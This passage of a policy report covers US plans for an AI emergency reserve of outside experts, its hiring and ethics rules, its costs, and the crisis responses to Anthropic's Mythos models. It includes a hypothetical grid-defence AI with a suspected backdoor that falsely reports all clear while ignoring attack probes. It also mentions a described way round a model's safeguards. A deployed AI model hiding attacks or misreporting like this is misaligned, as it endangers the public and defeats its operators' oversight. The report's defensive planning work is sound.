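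Recruitment to ordinary posts also fell. Agencies placed 318 adverts for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI posts between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when the Brookings study was published. If the two figures count the same kinds of job, the monthly rate fell by about 60%. US Tech Force has since brought in about 500 people for one or two years each, but that is about 2% of the number of technical employees that the Pentagon alone lost.

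Supporters of the cuts think a smaller workforce could be better. Mahmood, whose think tank is close to the administration, argues that strong legal protections make dismissing civil servants difficult and risky, so managers avoid hiring unless they have to. Many top researchers like small organisations with a clear mission, and Mahmood expects critical technology offices to become more attractive as the administration dismantles the "bloated administrative state". An official in Trump's cost-cutting campaign complained that the government had too little technical talent and needed to hire more.

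This argument has some merit. A manager who can dismiss a poor evaluator may be more willing to take a chance on an unusual candidate, and a crisis team of ten excellent people could outperform one of 30 average ones. A government could also shrink overall while employing more AI experts. But the argument is much weaker as a defence of how the administration made its cuts. Dismissing people because they are on probation removes the newest staff regardless of how good they are, and they are the most likely to know current AI systems. Future recruits also learn from such dismissals that joining the government is risky.

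Supporters and critics could settle part of this dispute with staffing data. If the administration is right, agencies should have a greater number of capable evaluators in 2027 than in 2024, and those evaluators should stay at least as long. The government would first have to record who does this work, which it has so far failed to do.

### Protecting institutes by law

Congress could give CAISI a permanent basis in law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would. Transformer expects the bill to make the centre harder for a hostile administration to close and perhaps easier to recruit for. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thinks it would let the centre do roughly what it does now, a little better.

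A statute alone is weak protection. The law behind the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, three decades after Congress stopped funding the office. Britain's institute survived a change of governing party in July 2024 without a law of its own, because the new government wanted to keep it. A law that only established CAISI would not have kept Burns in his post or the centre's reports public. A stronger law could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish a version of each assessment with the dangerous details removed.

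Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, State or Defense. Commerce exists to promote business, which can conflict with finding fault in American companies' products. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputers. But a move would disrupt a very small team for months, and some staff might leave before it was complete.

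### Giving people reasons to stay

Renewing fixed terms is probably the cheapest remedy. A recruit starting a second two-year term already has a clearance and knows the job, so renewal raises the useful months from 15 to 39. That is 2.6 times as much useful work for twice the salary. Participants in the roundtable recalled that nearly everyone in some fellowship programmes had stayed beyond their first term, which they linked to having a group of peers to share problems with. This evidence is anecdotal, but an agency could easily test it by offering renewals. It should make the offer at least six months before the term ends, because good people will otherwise start looking for other jobs.

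Experts who want to stay longer need a way to advance. Brookings recommends career ladders for technologists that offer as much chance of promotion as other specialist careers in government. It also suggests "bridge" jobs, in which experienced technologists join policy or oversight teams but keep doing some practical work. An evaluator might progress from running tests to designing them and then to deciding which dangers the institute should study. Bonuses can delay a departure, but they don't make the work more interesting. An institute of 25 people may have only two or three senior technical posts, so several agencies would need to share one ladder and let people move between them.

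Some experts will leave anyway, and an agency can keep in touch with them. It should ask each person for permission to record their contact details, the systems they know and when they last worked on a frontier model. The last item is important because their knowledge will go out of date quickly. The list costs very little and is a good place to start looking for reservists. It is not yet a reserve, because nobody on it has agreed to come back and their new employers have not agreed to release them.

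### Placing experts in laboratories

A government can also keep some of its experts in national laboratories or federally funded research centres, where they are less exposed to changes of administration. Staff there are not civil servants, so a hiring freeze or a purge of probationary employees doesn't directly affect them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint several centres, including MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to check the government's classified evaluations of frontier models. At present the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on mistakes.

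The centres' contracts with the government restrict their work for others, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, which would limit the extra cost. The arrangement would give their experts regular practice on the newest models, and the government could call on those experts in an emergency.

Distance from politics has drawbacks, however. CAISI's results had little influence even though the centre belongs to the department that formally restricted Mythos. An outside laboratory would be even further from the people who make such decisions, and it would lose its team if the sponsoring agency cut the contract. A laboratory therefore suits people who build tests, maintain equipment and do long research projects. The agency still needs a few experts who can read the laboratory's results overnight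 and explain them to a senior official in the morning.

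## Setting up a reserve of outside experts

To turn a list of contacts into a reserve, a government has to vet the experts, give them a legal status and agree terms with their employers. Each step takes weeks or months, and an agency that puts one off will have to do it during the crisis. An expert who has signed up but has no security clearance could spend the whole emergency waiting for one.

### How the American reserve took shape

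In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to study AI and defence, proposed a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps. According to NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government*, members would work at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The commission based the 38 days on the military reserve's schedule of one weekend a month and two weeks in summer. Members would teach officials about AI, help agencies buy it and guide projects. The commission did not list emergency response among their tasks.

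In November 2025, LawAI proposed a reserve for a different purpose, responding to AI crises. When a crisis began, members of its National AI Reserve Corps would work for the government for days or weeks at a time. LawAI thought this was the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough by itself.

The change makes the reserve easier to join but weakens its members' ties to government. Members can get to know an agency's people and computer systems by spending 38 days a year there, but hardly at all by attending two short exercises. Still, 38 days is nearly eight working weeks, which few senior researchers at a frontier company could spare every year.

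President Trump adopted the idea in a single sentence of NSPM-11, his memorandum of 5 June 2026. He gave the director of OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security. The memorandum set no date for the reserve to be ready, so OPM could meet the deadline just by starting work.

It also left most of the design open. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the members as "top non-governmental experts" but doesn't explain how the government would choose or pay them. Within a week, the law firm Crowell & Moring asked in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) on what terms the government would get access to companies' staff and their proprietary knowledge.

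On 1 December 2026, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website for the reserve. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises a report by The Washington Sun, which had obtained screenshots. The draft sought technology workers who would keep their jobs at private companies and advise the Defense Department during emergencies, helping leaders understand where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. Members would probably become special government employees, temporary officials who serve a limited number of days a year under lighter conflict-of-interest rules. OPM was still working on those rules with federal ethics officials. A spokesperson said staff had published the draft in error but that it reflected Trump's order.

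OPM may still change the draft, which appeared 59 days after the deadline. Applicants must be US citizens with security clearances, and the clearance requirement could greatly affect how soon the reserve is useful. If OPM accepts only people who already have a clearance, it can start quickly, but it will exclude the many company researchers who have never needed one. If it sponsors new clearances, it can choose from far more people, but the first people newly cleared for Top Secret access would probably not be ready before the summer of 2027.

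### Who joins

LawAI wants the reserve to include independent researchers and staff from companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. Company staff usually know the newest models best but have the most serious conflicts of interest. Staff at the research centres often have security clearances already. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models, have relevant experience and fewer commercial ties, but they are small and might have to suspend much of their work if several employees left at once. One expert told LawAI that some universities resist releasing staff for government service even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice.

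The citizenship rule for security clearances excludes many people from all these groups. LawAI cites a White House finding that non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates American institutions awarded in 2022. The share among experienced experts may be lower, since some immigrants later become citizens and others leave the country. Even so, a reserve that accepts only citizens will miss a large part of the field.

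The government can partly work around this by granting some non-citizens limited access to classified information and by using a federal hiring rule that lets agencies employ non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available. A simpler solution would be a second group of reservists who handle only unclassified work. For example, someone who tests how easily users can bypass a public model's safeguards may not need classified information. The draft website offered no such option, and LawAI left the question of non-citizens to other researchers.

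### Who vets them

A reserve has to check applicants' technical ability as well as their trustworthiness. Personnel officers often treat an advanced degree as a sign of ability, but some excellent AI researchers don't have one. Evaluators from CAISI or the national laboratories could judge applicants much better. But CAISI is too small to assess hundreds of people at once, so the reserve would have to admit members in small groups or pay other experts to help.

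Security vetting takes longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and Top Secret access can take a year or more. Investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency over $5,000. Interim clearances can save several months, but LawAI found that some agencies restrict people who hold them so heavily that they can do little useful work.

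Agencies are supposed to accept each other's security clearances, but a transfer can take weeks or months, even when the new job requires no higher level of access. A reservist whom OPM had cleared in advance could arrive at the Energy Department during a crisis and still have to wait. To prevent such delays, the reserve would need written agreements with every agency likely to call on it, and could test them by sending a few members to a different agency for each exercise.

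Past drug use is another obstacle, particularly for recruits from Silicon Valley. LawAI's interviewees said that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others disregard use from several years ago. Agencies can make exceptions for people they badly need, but they seem to have no consistent standards for doing so. If the reserve published one rule for all its members, applicants could judge their chances before spending months applying.

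### The legal routes

American law has no special category for an AI reservist, so an agency has to combine existing rules, most of which Congress and OPM wrote for other purposes. The table shows the main choices, based on LawAI's analysis.

| Route | Who is eligible | Duration | Pay | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act posting | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in their job | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | Agency and employer agree how to share the cost | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies and independent researchers |
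| Expert or consultant appointment | Experts from any employer, or none | No limit for occasional work | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or unpaid | Possibly fast, but the agency must review each role | Members can't do the work of regular employees |
| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the version; most are open to company staff | From 60 days in a year to four years; some occasional work has no limit | Ordinary federal pay | Weeks or months, perhaps days in a crisis | No unpaid or shared-cost option |
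| Special government employee status | People the agency hires by another route | No more than 130 expected days in any 365 | Depends on the hiring route; members can keep an outside salary | May reduce delays over conflicts of interest | Gives no power to hire, and the main conflict rules still apply |
| Standby contract | Companies and other organisations with suitable staff | As the contract provides | The contractor bills for its work | Months to set up, then usually weeks for each order | The agency needs its own experts to supervise |

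An agency must use one of the hiring routes to bring in a special government employee. For example, it might appoint an engineer as an expert and classify the engineer as a special government employee because it expects to need no more than 130 days' work in the next year. If a crisis unexpectedly requires more days, the engineer keeps that status until the year ends.

Most of these routes allow what LawAI calls "zero-hour" service, in which the agency hires and vets members in advance but they work only when called. Even if an appointment takes months to arrange, the member can be available within a day of being called.

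The ban on experts and consultants doing regular employees' work could cause trouble, even though these appointments look like the obvious choice for company staff. If CAISI brought in ten outside evaluators to test a dangerous model, they would be doing the same work as its own staff, so lawyers might narrow their duties or refuse the appointments. Agencies also have little practice with such appointments. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, had just nine unpaid experts and consultants in the 2021 financial year.

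One version of Schedule A avoids this problem. Schedule A lets agencies fill certain posts without the usual examination of candidates, and it includes a category for technical experts who work occasionally. They can continue indefinitely if they work less than 1,040 hours a year, or 130 eight-hour days, which is almost exactly the limit for special government employees. This category is probably the best existing route for people from companies. Another version, for critical hiring needs, might be quicker if nobody had prepared, but those appointments end after 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

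The Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits universities and nonprofits better, because they can keep paying the staff they lend while the government covers part of the cost or none of it. Agencies can't certify an organisation as eligible until it has a specific person to lend. Once one agency has certified it, the others can rely on that decision. A reserve could therefore arrange one posting from each important laboratory well before a crisis, to speed up later postings.

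OPM could also write a new Schedule A category for AI emergencies without asking Congress. That makes it a sensible agency to set up the reserve, even though it has little experience with emergencies. But only Congress could change the pay rules, so LawAI would prefer a new law. It points out that Congress often creates special hiring powers in a sentence or two. One such law lets the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts.

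### Using contracts instead

An agency can avoid much of the employment law involved in hiring experts directly by using contracts instead. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, signs contracts for goods and services before disasters happen, then places orders when it needs them. An AI agency could do the same with several security firms and research organisations. They would compete for each order, although some specialities may have only a handful of suppliers.

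Even with a contract in place, an order generally takes weeks, and sometimes up to two months. That is too slow for responding to a model spreading across networks. A retainer would work better, because the contractor's staff could get clearances and building passes beforehand and bill only for the hours they worked. Agencies may also be able to redirect people who already work for them under other contracts. LawAI doubts that this would supply all the necessary skills, since many existing technology contracts deal with routine computer systems.

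Contractors may advise officials and do technical work, but they can't make the government's decisions or direct its employees. The agency therefore needs staff who understand the advice well enough to propose an alternative. NSCAI warned that agencies that rely entirely on contractors for digital expertise will lose the ability to judge technology for themselves. A contractor could then in effect decide whether to shut a system down, even though an official would sign the order.

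### Pay and company shares

Pay is a much smaller problem for a reserve than for a permanent team. The $163,000 limit on experts' pay is about $630 a working day. Someone who earns $500,000 a year at an AI company makes about $1,900 a day, so they would lose about $26,000 over 20 days of service if the company stopped paying them. Special government employees, who serve temporarily, can avoid even that loss. They are exempt from the ban on outside pay for government work that applies to nearly all other federal employees, so they may keep collecting their normal salary, even for days when the government also pays them.

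This makes service affordable, but a company may then be paying someone who advises the government about AI. A criminal law bars federal employees, including temporary and unpaid ones, from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of their spouse or outside employer.

Company shares can create a conflict of interest from the day the company grants them, even if the employee can't sell them yet. Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company holds such shares when its model starts helping people attack hospitals. She may know the model better than anyone in government, but the law would normally stop her from advising on whether to shut it down. She could still help as a representative of her company, and officials would treat what she told them as coming from an interested party.

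A reservist could also have a conflict of interest in a crisis at a rival company, if shutting down the rival's model would clearly benefit her own employer. And if officials were considering limits on every frontier model, they might be unable to use any reservists who worked for the companies that make those models. A reserve drawn mostly from four or five companies could therefore lose much of its strength in a crisis that affects the whole industry.

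According to the draft website, members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That is a good basic rule, but it may not cover matters affecting their employers' rivals or the whole industry. OPM would also have to decide what counts as "tied", for example when a member's employer has invested in the company whose model has failed.

Selling the shares would remove this financial interest, but few people will do that for two weeks' work. Agencies can sometimes grant waivers case by case. They can also set up information barriers so that a reservist works on one technical problem without seeing companies' secrets or joining discussions about regulation. The personal conflict rules mostly don't apply to contractors' staff, but agencies still have to stop the contractor from using what it learns to win future business.

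The rules also affect people after they return to their normal jobs. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter if they played a substantial part in it and the government has a stake in it. MIT's lawyers interpret this cautiously and tell staff that if they work on something for the government, they won't be able to work on it at MIT. An academic who studies AI failures might refuse to investigate one for the government if that meant giving up research on it afterwards.

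Ethics lawyers could do most of this work before a crisis. Each reservist would report their employer, shares, outside income and spouse's job, and the lawyers would list the companies whose affairs that person must avoid. When an incident began, the reserve could then see within minutes who was free to work on it. The lists would need updating at least once a year, and whenever someone changed jobs.

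Public trust may be harder to earn. Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign, DOGE, also used special government employees, and their conflicts of interest drew heavy criticism. Wolfram quotes Dan Meyer, an employment lawyer, as saying of unpaid service, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." A reserve could gain some trust by publishing its members' employers and a summary of its conflict-of-interest rules, although some members may not want hostile governments to know that they have clearances.

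### The employer's consent

Employers can prevent a reserve from working even after its members have signed up. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the lending organisation can end a posting at any time. The Office of Personnel Management asks for 30 days' notice where possible, but a laboratory facing its own emergency could recall its expert immediately.

LawAI proposes employment protection like that of military reservists, whose employers must generally take them back after service. This would reassure individuals, but a legal right to leave could also do harm. If the government called up half of a company's security team during an attempt to steal a dangerous model, the theft might be more likely to succeed. Agreements with employers should therefore limit how many people the government can take from one team, and let it borrow different people when the employer is part of the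 crisis.

Companies might cooperate because their staff would gain useful contacts and experience, and because a company whose model was involved might limit the damage to its reputation by helping. But they would also lose valuable people at a bad moment, and they may worry about rivals' employees seeing their secrets. LawAI suggests encouraging them with public recognition, tax incentives or modest payments.

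The law firm Crowell & Moring wondered whether taking part in the reserve would become an unofficial condition of doing business with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Companies have some reason to worry, because the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. However, it doesn't list refusing to lend staff as a reason to end a contract. Pressure might fill the reserve quickly, but a reluctant company could nominate the people it would miss least. The reserve would probably get better members if it chose individuals on merit and then asked their employers for permission.

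### Training days and who may call

Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially likely to be poorly coordinated. Members come from different organisations, have rarely worked together, and may not know whose instructions to follow. LawAI suggests joint exercises perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside large AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. Two three-day exercises would use six of the 130 days a special government employee can work in a year. The reserve could also use the first exercise to issue computers, passwords and passes, a process that normally takes an agency a few weeks.

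Somebody has to run all this between emergencies. LawAI considered four homes for the reserve:

- The White House would attract good people, but its offices have little capacity to hire staff, and a new president may close them.
- The Energy Department has many scientists and long experience of working with outside laboratories, although emergency response is not its main job.
- The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers and already runs a reserve of federal staff for disasters. But several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored, because of its bureaucracy and some of its other work.
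- NIST has CAISI, whose staff understand AI failures but are already overstretched.

Trump instead put OPM in charge, with Homeland Security in a supporting role. OPM might therefore recruit more easily if it presented the reserve as its own programme and gave members a choice of assignments.

The founding rules should also name the officials who can call up members. The memorandum describes a reserve that broadly supports federal work on AI and national security, but the draft website mentioned advice only to the Defense Department. If only the Defense Department could call up members, a civilian department dealing with a damaged power grid or an AI-designed pathogen would have to ask it for them first.

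### Reserves and panels elsewhere

Other governments, and the US Army, have tried different combinations of these choices, though mostly for cybersecurity or general advice.

| Body | Who serves | Terms | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army's Detachment 201 | Senior technology executives | Part-time military officers, about 120 hours a year | Advice on technology |
| Estonia's volunteer cyber unit | Computer specialists and other volunteers | Unpaid members of a national defence organisation | Training and help with cyber incidents |
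| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Private security companies | Contracts signed in advance | Help with large cyber incidents |
| EU AI Act's scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Appointed by the European Commission | Advice and warnings about AI models |

The US Army created Detachment 201 in June 2025, when it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They included senior figures from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI. Military rank settles some questions that the organizers of a civilian reserve have to work out, such as whose orders members follow. But critics immediately raised conflicts of interest, because the executives came from companies that sell technology to the armed forces or hope to. The four members each work 15 days a year, which is enough to give generals useful advice but not to staff a crisis team.

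Estonia is a better example of volunteers who train for emergencies. In 2007, cyber attacks disrupted its government, banks and newspapers, and computer specialists from many organisations helped to respond. The country later gave volunteers like these a permanent place in the Estonian Defence League, an existing volunteer organisation. They practise together while keeping their civilian jobs. But Estonia is small enough for many of its specialists to know one another, and it has an obvious common threat. Its volunteers' employers are also more likely to be victims of an attack than suspects, whereas an AI reservist may work for the company whose model caused the harm.

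The EU Cybersecurity Reserve contracts with companies that governments can ask for help during a serious incident. An EU law that took effect in February 2025 created the reserve, and the EU's cybersecurity agency received €36 million to run it for three years. If nobody needs the hours the EU has already paid for, the companies can use them to help organisations prepare for attacks. An AI reserve could similarly have contractors test important AI systems when they aren't needed for an incident, which would also teach them how those systems work.

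Members of the AI Act's scientific panel must be independent of AI developers, so the public has less reason to suspect them of protecting an employer. They advise the European Commission's AI Office and can formally alert it to a model that may pose serious risks. But the independence requirement excludes the engineers who are building the newest models, and members have no duty to set aside other work in an emergency.

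An American reserve could combine two of these approaches. Company engineers would do urgent technical work, and a small panel with no ties to AI companies would check their most important conclusions. The check would take time, but a team might need it for only one or two decisions, such as whether to shut down a competitor's model.

### Whether part-timers can replace permanent staff

Critics of the American reserve suspect that the government wants volunteers to make up for the technical staff it has lost. Wolfram reports that the main federal agency for cybersecurity has by itself lost over 1,000 staff. Outside advisers are only a "band aid" and the government needs more than that, according to Loren DeJonge Schulman, who works at the Federation of American Scientists. NSCAI, which wanted a reserve, also accepted that part-time employees cannot replace full-time ones.

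They are right about everyday work. Reservists can't watch for early signs of danger, maintain a testing laboratory or get to know an agency's systems in six days a year. A reserve of 180 provides 1,080 days of exercises a year, while US Tech Force's 500 or so engineers provide 110,000 working days, at 220 each. Most of the engineers have other work to do, but even 5% of their time would be about five times what the reservists give in a year without a crisis.

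Supporters of a reserve answer that the government can't afford to employ enough experts for a rare emergency, and that people in industry stay more up to date. The table gives a rough estimate of what a reserve might cost, assuming 180 members who are each paid $627 a day. In the earlier example, a list of about that size yields 60 people.

| Item | Assumption | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Office that runs the reserve | Ten staff at $200,000 each | $2 million |
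| Clearances | $5,000 a member, spread over three years | $0.3 million |
| Exercises | Six days for all 180 members | $0.68 million |
| One crisis | 20 days for 60 members | $0.75 million |
| Total | | About $3.7 million |

Sixty permanent experts paid $250,600 each, the usual limit on total federal pay, would cost about $15 million a year, four times as much as the reserve. Neither figure includes travel, benefits or computing. The reserve's real cost is also higher than its figure suggests because employers would cover part of it by continuing to pay members' salaries.

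The comparison changes if cost is measured per day of work. A permanent expert costs about $1,140 per working day. With one crisis a year, the reserve costs about $3,100 per day of crisis work, and in a year without a crisis it still costs about $3 million. The reserve is therefore an expensive way to get ordinary work done, though it makes many more people available in an emergency at a low cost.

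The government could spend the same $15 million on 45 permanent experts and the reserve. It would then have about 105 people in a crisis instead of 60, but would lose the daily work of 15 permanent staff. That is probably a good trade for a government with 60 experts, but a bad one for CAISI, which has 20 or 30 and might have to cut its team by half to pay for a reserve. CAISI would need new money, because the staff left after such a cut would also have to brief the reservists and check their work.

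The balance also depends on how often crises happen. Each further call-up on the same scale adds only about $750,000 in pay, but takes members away from their ordinary jobs for another 20 days. After two or three call-ups in a year, many employers would probably stop releasing people, and the government would do better to hire more permanent staff.

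## Calling experts up in a crisis

A reserve is useful only if an official calls it up and its members can then get access to the failing system. Hiring and training take months, which leaves time to correct mistakes, but a call-up may leave only a few hours. A government therefore has to settle beforehand who decides what.

### From the first sign to stand-down

A response has eight steps. They overlap, since experts are still diagnosing the problem while officials contain the damage. Each step needs someone who can make the decision and a legal basis for making it.

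| Step | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whoever notices first, often a company or an operator | A duty to report, and someone to report to |
| Activation | A duty officer, then a minister or agency head | Authority to call reservists and spend money |
| Choice of lead agency | The president's or prime minister's office | A rule agreed in advance |
| Access to systems and logs | The system's owner, or a court | Consent, a contract clause or a legal order |
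| Diagnosis | The head of the technical team | Permission to copy data and test the model |
| Containment | The owner, or an official with emergency powers | Power to restrict the system or switch it off |
| Advice | The head of the lead agency | Direct access to the decision-maker |
| Stand-down | The official who approved the call-up | Conditions for ending it, written on the first day |

Activating a few people should be easy. At $627 a day, the rate in the earlier cost example, calling up five reservists for two days costs about $6,300. A duty officer could call them up without a minister's approval and send them home if the alarm is false. Calling up 60 people takes them away from companies that may need them, so someone senior should approve it.

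Two agencies may each have a good claim to lead. In 2016 an American presidential directive on cyber incidents put the FBI in charge of investigating and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. That division works for an attack, but an AI system can also fail without an attacker, and responders may not know on the first day which has happened. Until they know, the simplest rule is that the department responsible for the damaged service leads.

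Experts can't examine a private company's model without the company's consent or a legal order. A government that buys an AI system can secure the right to its logs in the contract. For other models, American officials rely mostly on voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses.

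### A suspect AI on the power grid

In LawAI's power-grid scenario, several regional organisations that run American transmission lines share an AI system that defends them against cyber attacks. Operators notice small, unexplained changes in power flow while the AI reports that all is clear. It has also stopped flagging a kind of probe it used to catch. A week earlier, a country known for its cyber weapons invaded an American ally.

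If the AI contains a backdoor, leaving it on may help the attacker. Switching it off returns each organisation to its own older system, without automatic detection across regions, just when an attack is most likely. Either choice could lead to serious harm. LawAI cites the federal energy regulator's finding that grid damage during a 2021 winter storm caused over 200 deaths and cost tens of billions of dollars.

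Officials can use a rough calculation to decide how much certainty to wait for. Suppose that leaving the AI on would cause $20 billion of damage on average if it has a backdoor, and no extra damage if it doesn't. Switching it off would cause $2 billion of damage on average in either case, because the older systems miss more attacks. Switching off is then better if the probability of a backdoor is above 10% ($2 billion ÷ $20 billion).

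The figures are invented, and deaths are hard to include, but the calculation shows that experts may not have to prove there is a backdoor before officials act. Work unrelated to the model can also lower the threshold, which falls to 5% if engineers get the older systems ready and halve the cost of switching off. Operators should therefore start preparing those systems on the first day, before anyone has finished examining the AI.

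They could also switch the AI off in one region at a time, or leave it running but watch for probes by other means. An attacker might notice either change and strike sooner.

LawAI lists the experts' tasks but gives no timetable, so the timings below are illustrative.

| Period | Operators | Technical experts | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Save the logs; stop relying on the all-clear; prepare the older systems | Copy the model; compare the probes it ignored with those it used to flag | Name a lead agency; get the owners' consent; warn others who use the model |
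| First week | Run the older systems alongside the AI; practise taking manual control | Search the copy for the trigger; trace who supplied and altered the model; write tests for other infrastructure | Rule out insiders; decide whether to switch the AI off, and where |
| First month | Install a replacement | Check the replacement for the same flaw; hand over to permanent staff | End any emergency orders; release the reservists |

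The experts may never be sure that they have removed a backdoor, because there could be triggers they haven't found. LawAI therefore has them design a manual override and plan to replace the whole system.

Officials told LawAI that the task force would probably include the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Energy Department, CAISI, the cyber defence agency CISA, the disaster agency FEMA, and the electricity regulators. The Energy Department seems the best choice to lead because it has the national laboratories and its secretary can give grid operators emergency orders under the Federal Power Act, lasting up to 15 days at a time.

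The secretary can use that power only after the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing. For a cyber incident, this generally means that someone is attacking the grid or is about to. The law doesn't clearly cover an AI that has merely malfunctioned, so the experts' first finding may affect whether the secretary can act. The law also doesn't clearly cover the company that built the AI, whose help the experts would need. If the company refused, the FBI might have to seek a warrant.

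CAISI would also feel the strain. Sending five evaluators to the task force would take between a sixth and a quarter of its staff.

### How two governments responded to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models gave the British and American governments a real test. The company announced Mythos Preview in April. It had noticed the danger itself and briefed senior American officials before the announcement, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). In June the company released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected organisations and a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to the public.

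| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | The US Treasury Secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs |
| 13 April | 6 | AISI publishes its test results |
| 15 April | 8 | British ministers write to businesses |
| 21 April | 14 | The NSA is using the model and CAISI is reportedly testing it, but CISA has no access |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signs an order on testing frontier models |
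| Early June | About 60 | CISA gets full access to Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | 66 | The Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | 84 | The department lifts the restrictions |

According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, AISI only had to determine whether Mythos was a real advance in hacking ability and where the risk lay. It could compare Mythos directly with older models on the same tests. The work may have taken longer than the six days, since AISI had early access and could have started before the announcement.

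AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of these before April 2025. In the second, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thought this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed to finish another simulation, built around industrial control systems. Nobody was defending these networks, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

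Two days later, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats*, that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any other model AISI had assessed. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get the basics right and sign up for official warnings. This advice fitted AISI's finding that poorly protected systems were most at risk, but the ministers didn't mention that the test networks had no defenders.

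The finding changed further as officials passed it on. A week after the ministers' letter, Ofcom's *Letter to operators of an essential service* described Mythos as only "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses. AISI could have prevented this by giving every department the same two or three sentences. By May the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were also planning to brief banks and insurers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

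The first American action was faster. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported. Many of the executives were already in Washington, which helped. But the government had published no test results of its own by then, so the banks couldn't compare the warning with independent evidence.

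American experts were working on Anthropic's Mythos model in separate places. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found that more than 40 companies and organisations had the model two weeks after the announcement. The NSA was using it, although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA, which protects civilian agencies and helps infrastructure companies, had received only a briefing. When CISA later got full access, the White House cyber office still hadn't set clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

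Britain did much better at turning its tests into public advice, but it had an easier task. Ministers only had to warn businesses and recommend familiar precautions, not decide whether a company could release its product. Nobody has shown how many businesses followed the advice. The Record reported that some researchers, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat.

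### The shutdown in June

The American government faced that harder decision in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested the model and approved its release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported.

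The department issued the order under a 2018 export control law. It had often sent private letters under that law to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this order unprecedented. As written, the order applied even to AISI's British staff, who had helped test Fable's safeguards.

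Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the concern. Officials had described a way round Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

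The warning seems to have come from outside the testing bodies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. CAISI and the White House cyber office joined talks with Anthropic the following Monday. The talks ended without agreement on whether the concern was valid, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

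Evaluators could have settled part of this dispute by making the same request to Fable and to several public models and comparing the results, which would probably have taken a day or less. Both sides would then have had the same facts, though officials would still have had to decide how much risk to accept. If officials thought the danger too urgent to wait, they could have restricted Fable first and set a deadline of two or three days for the comparison.

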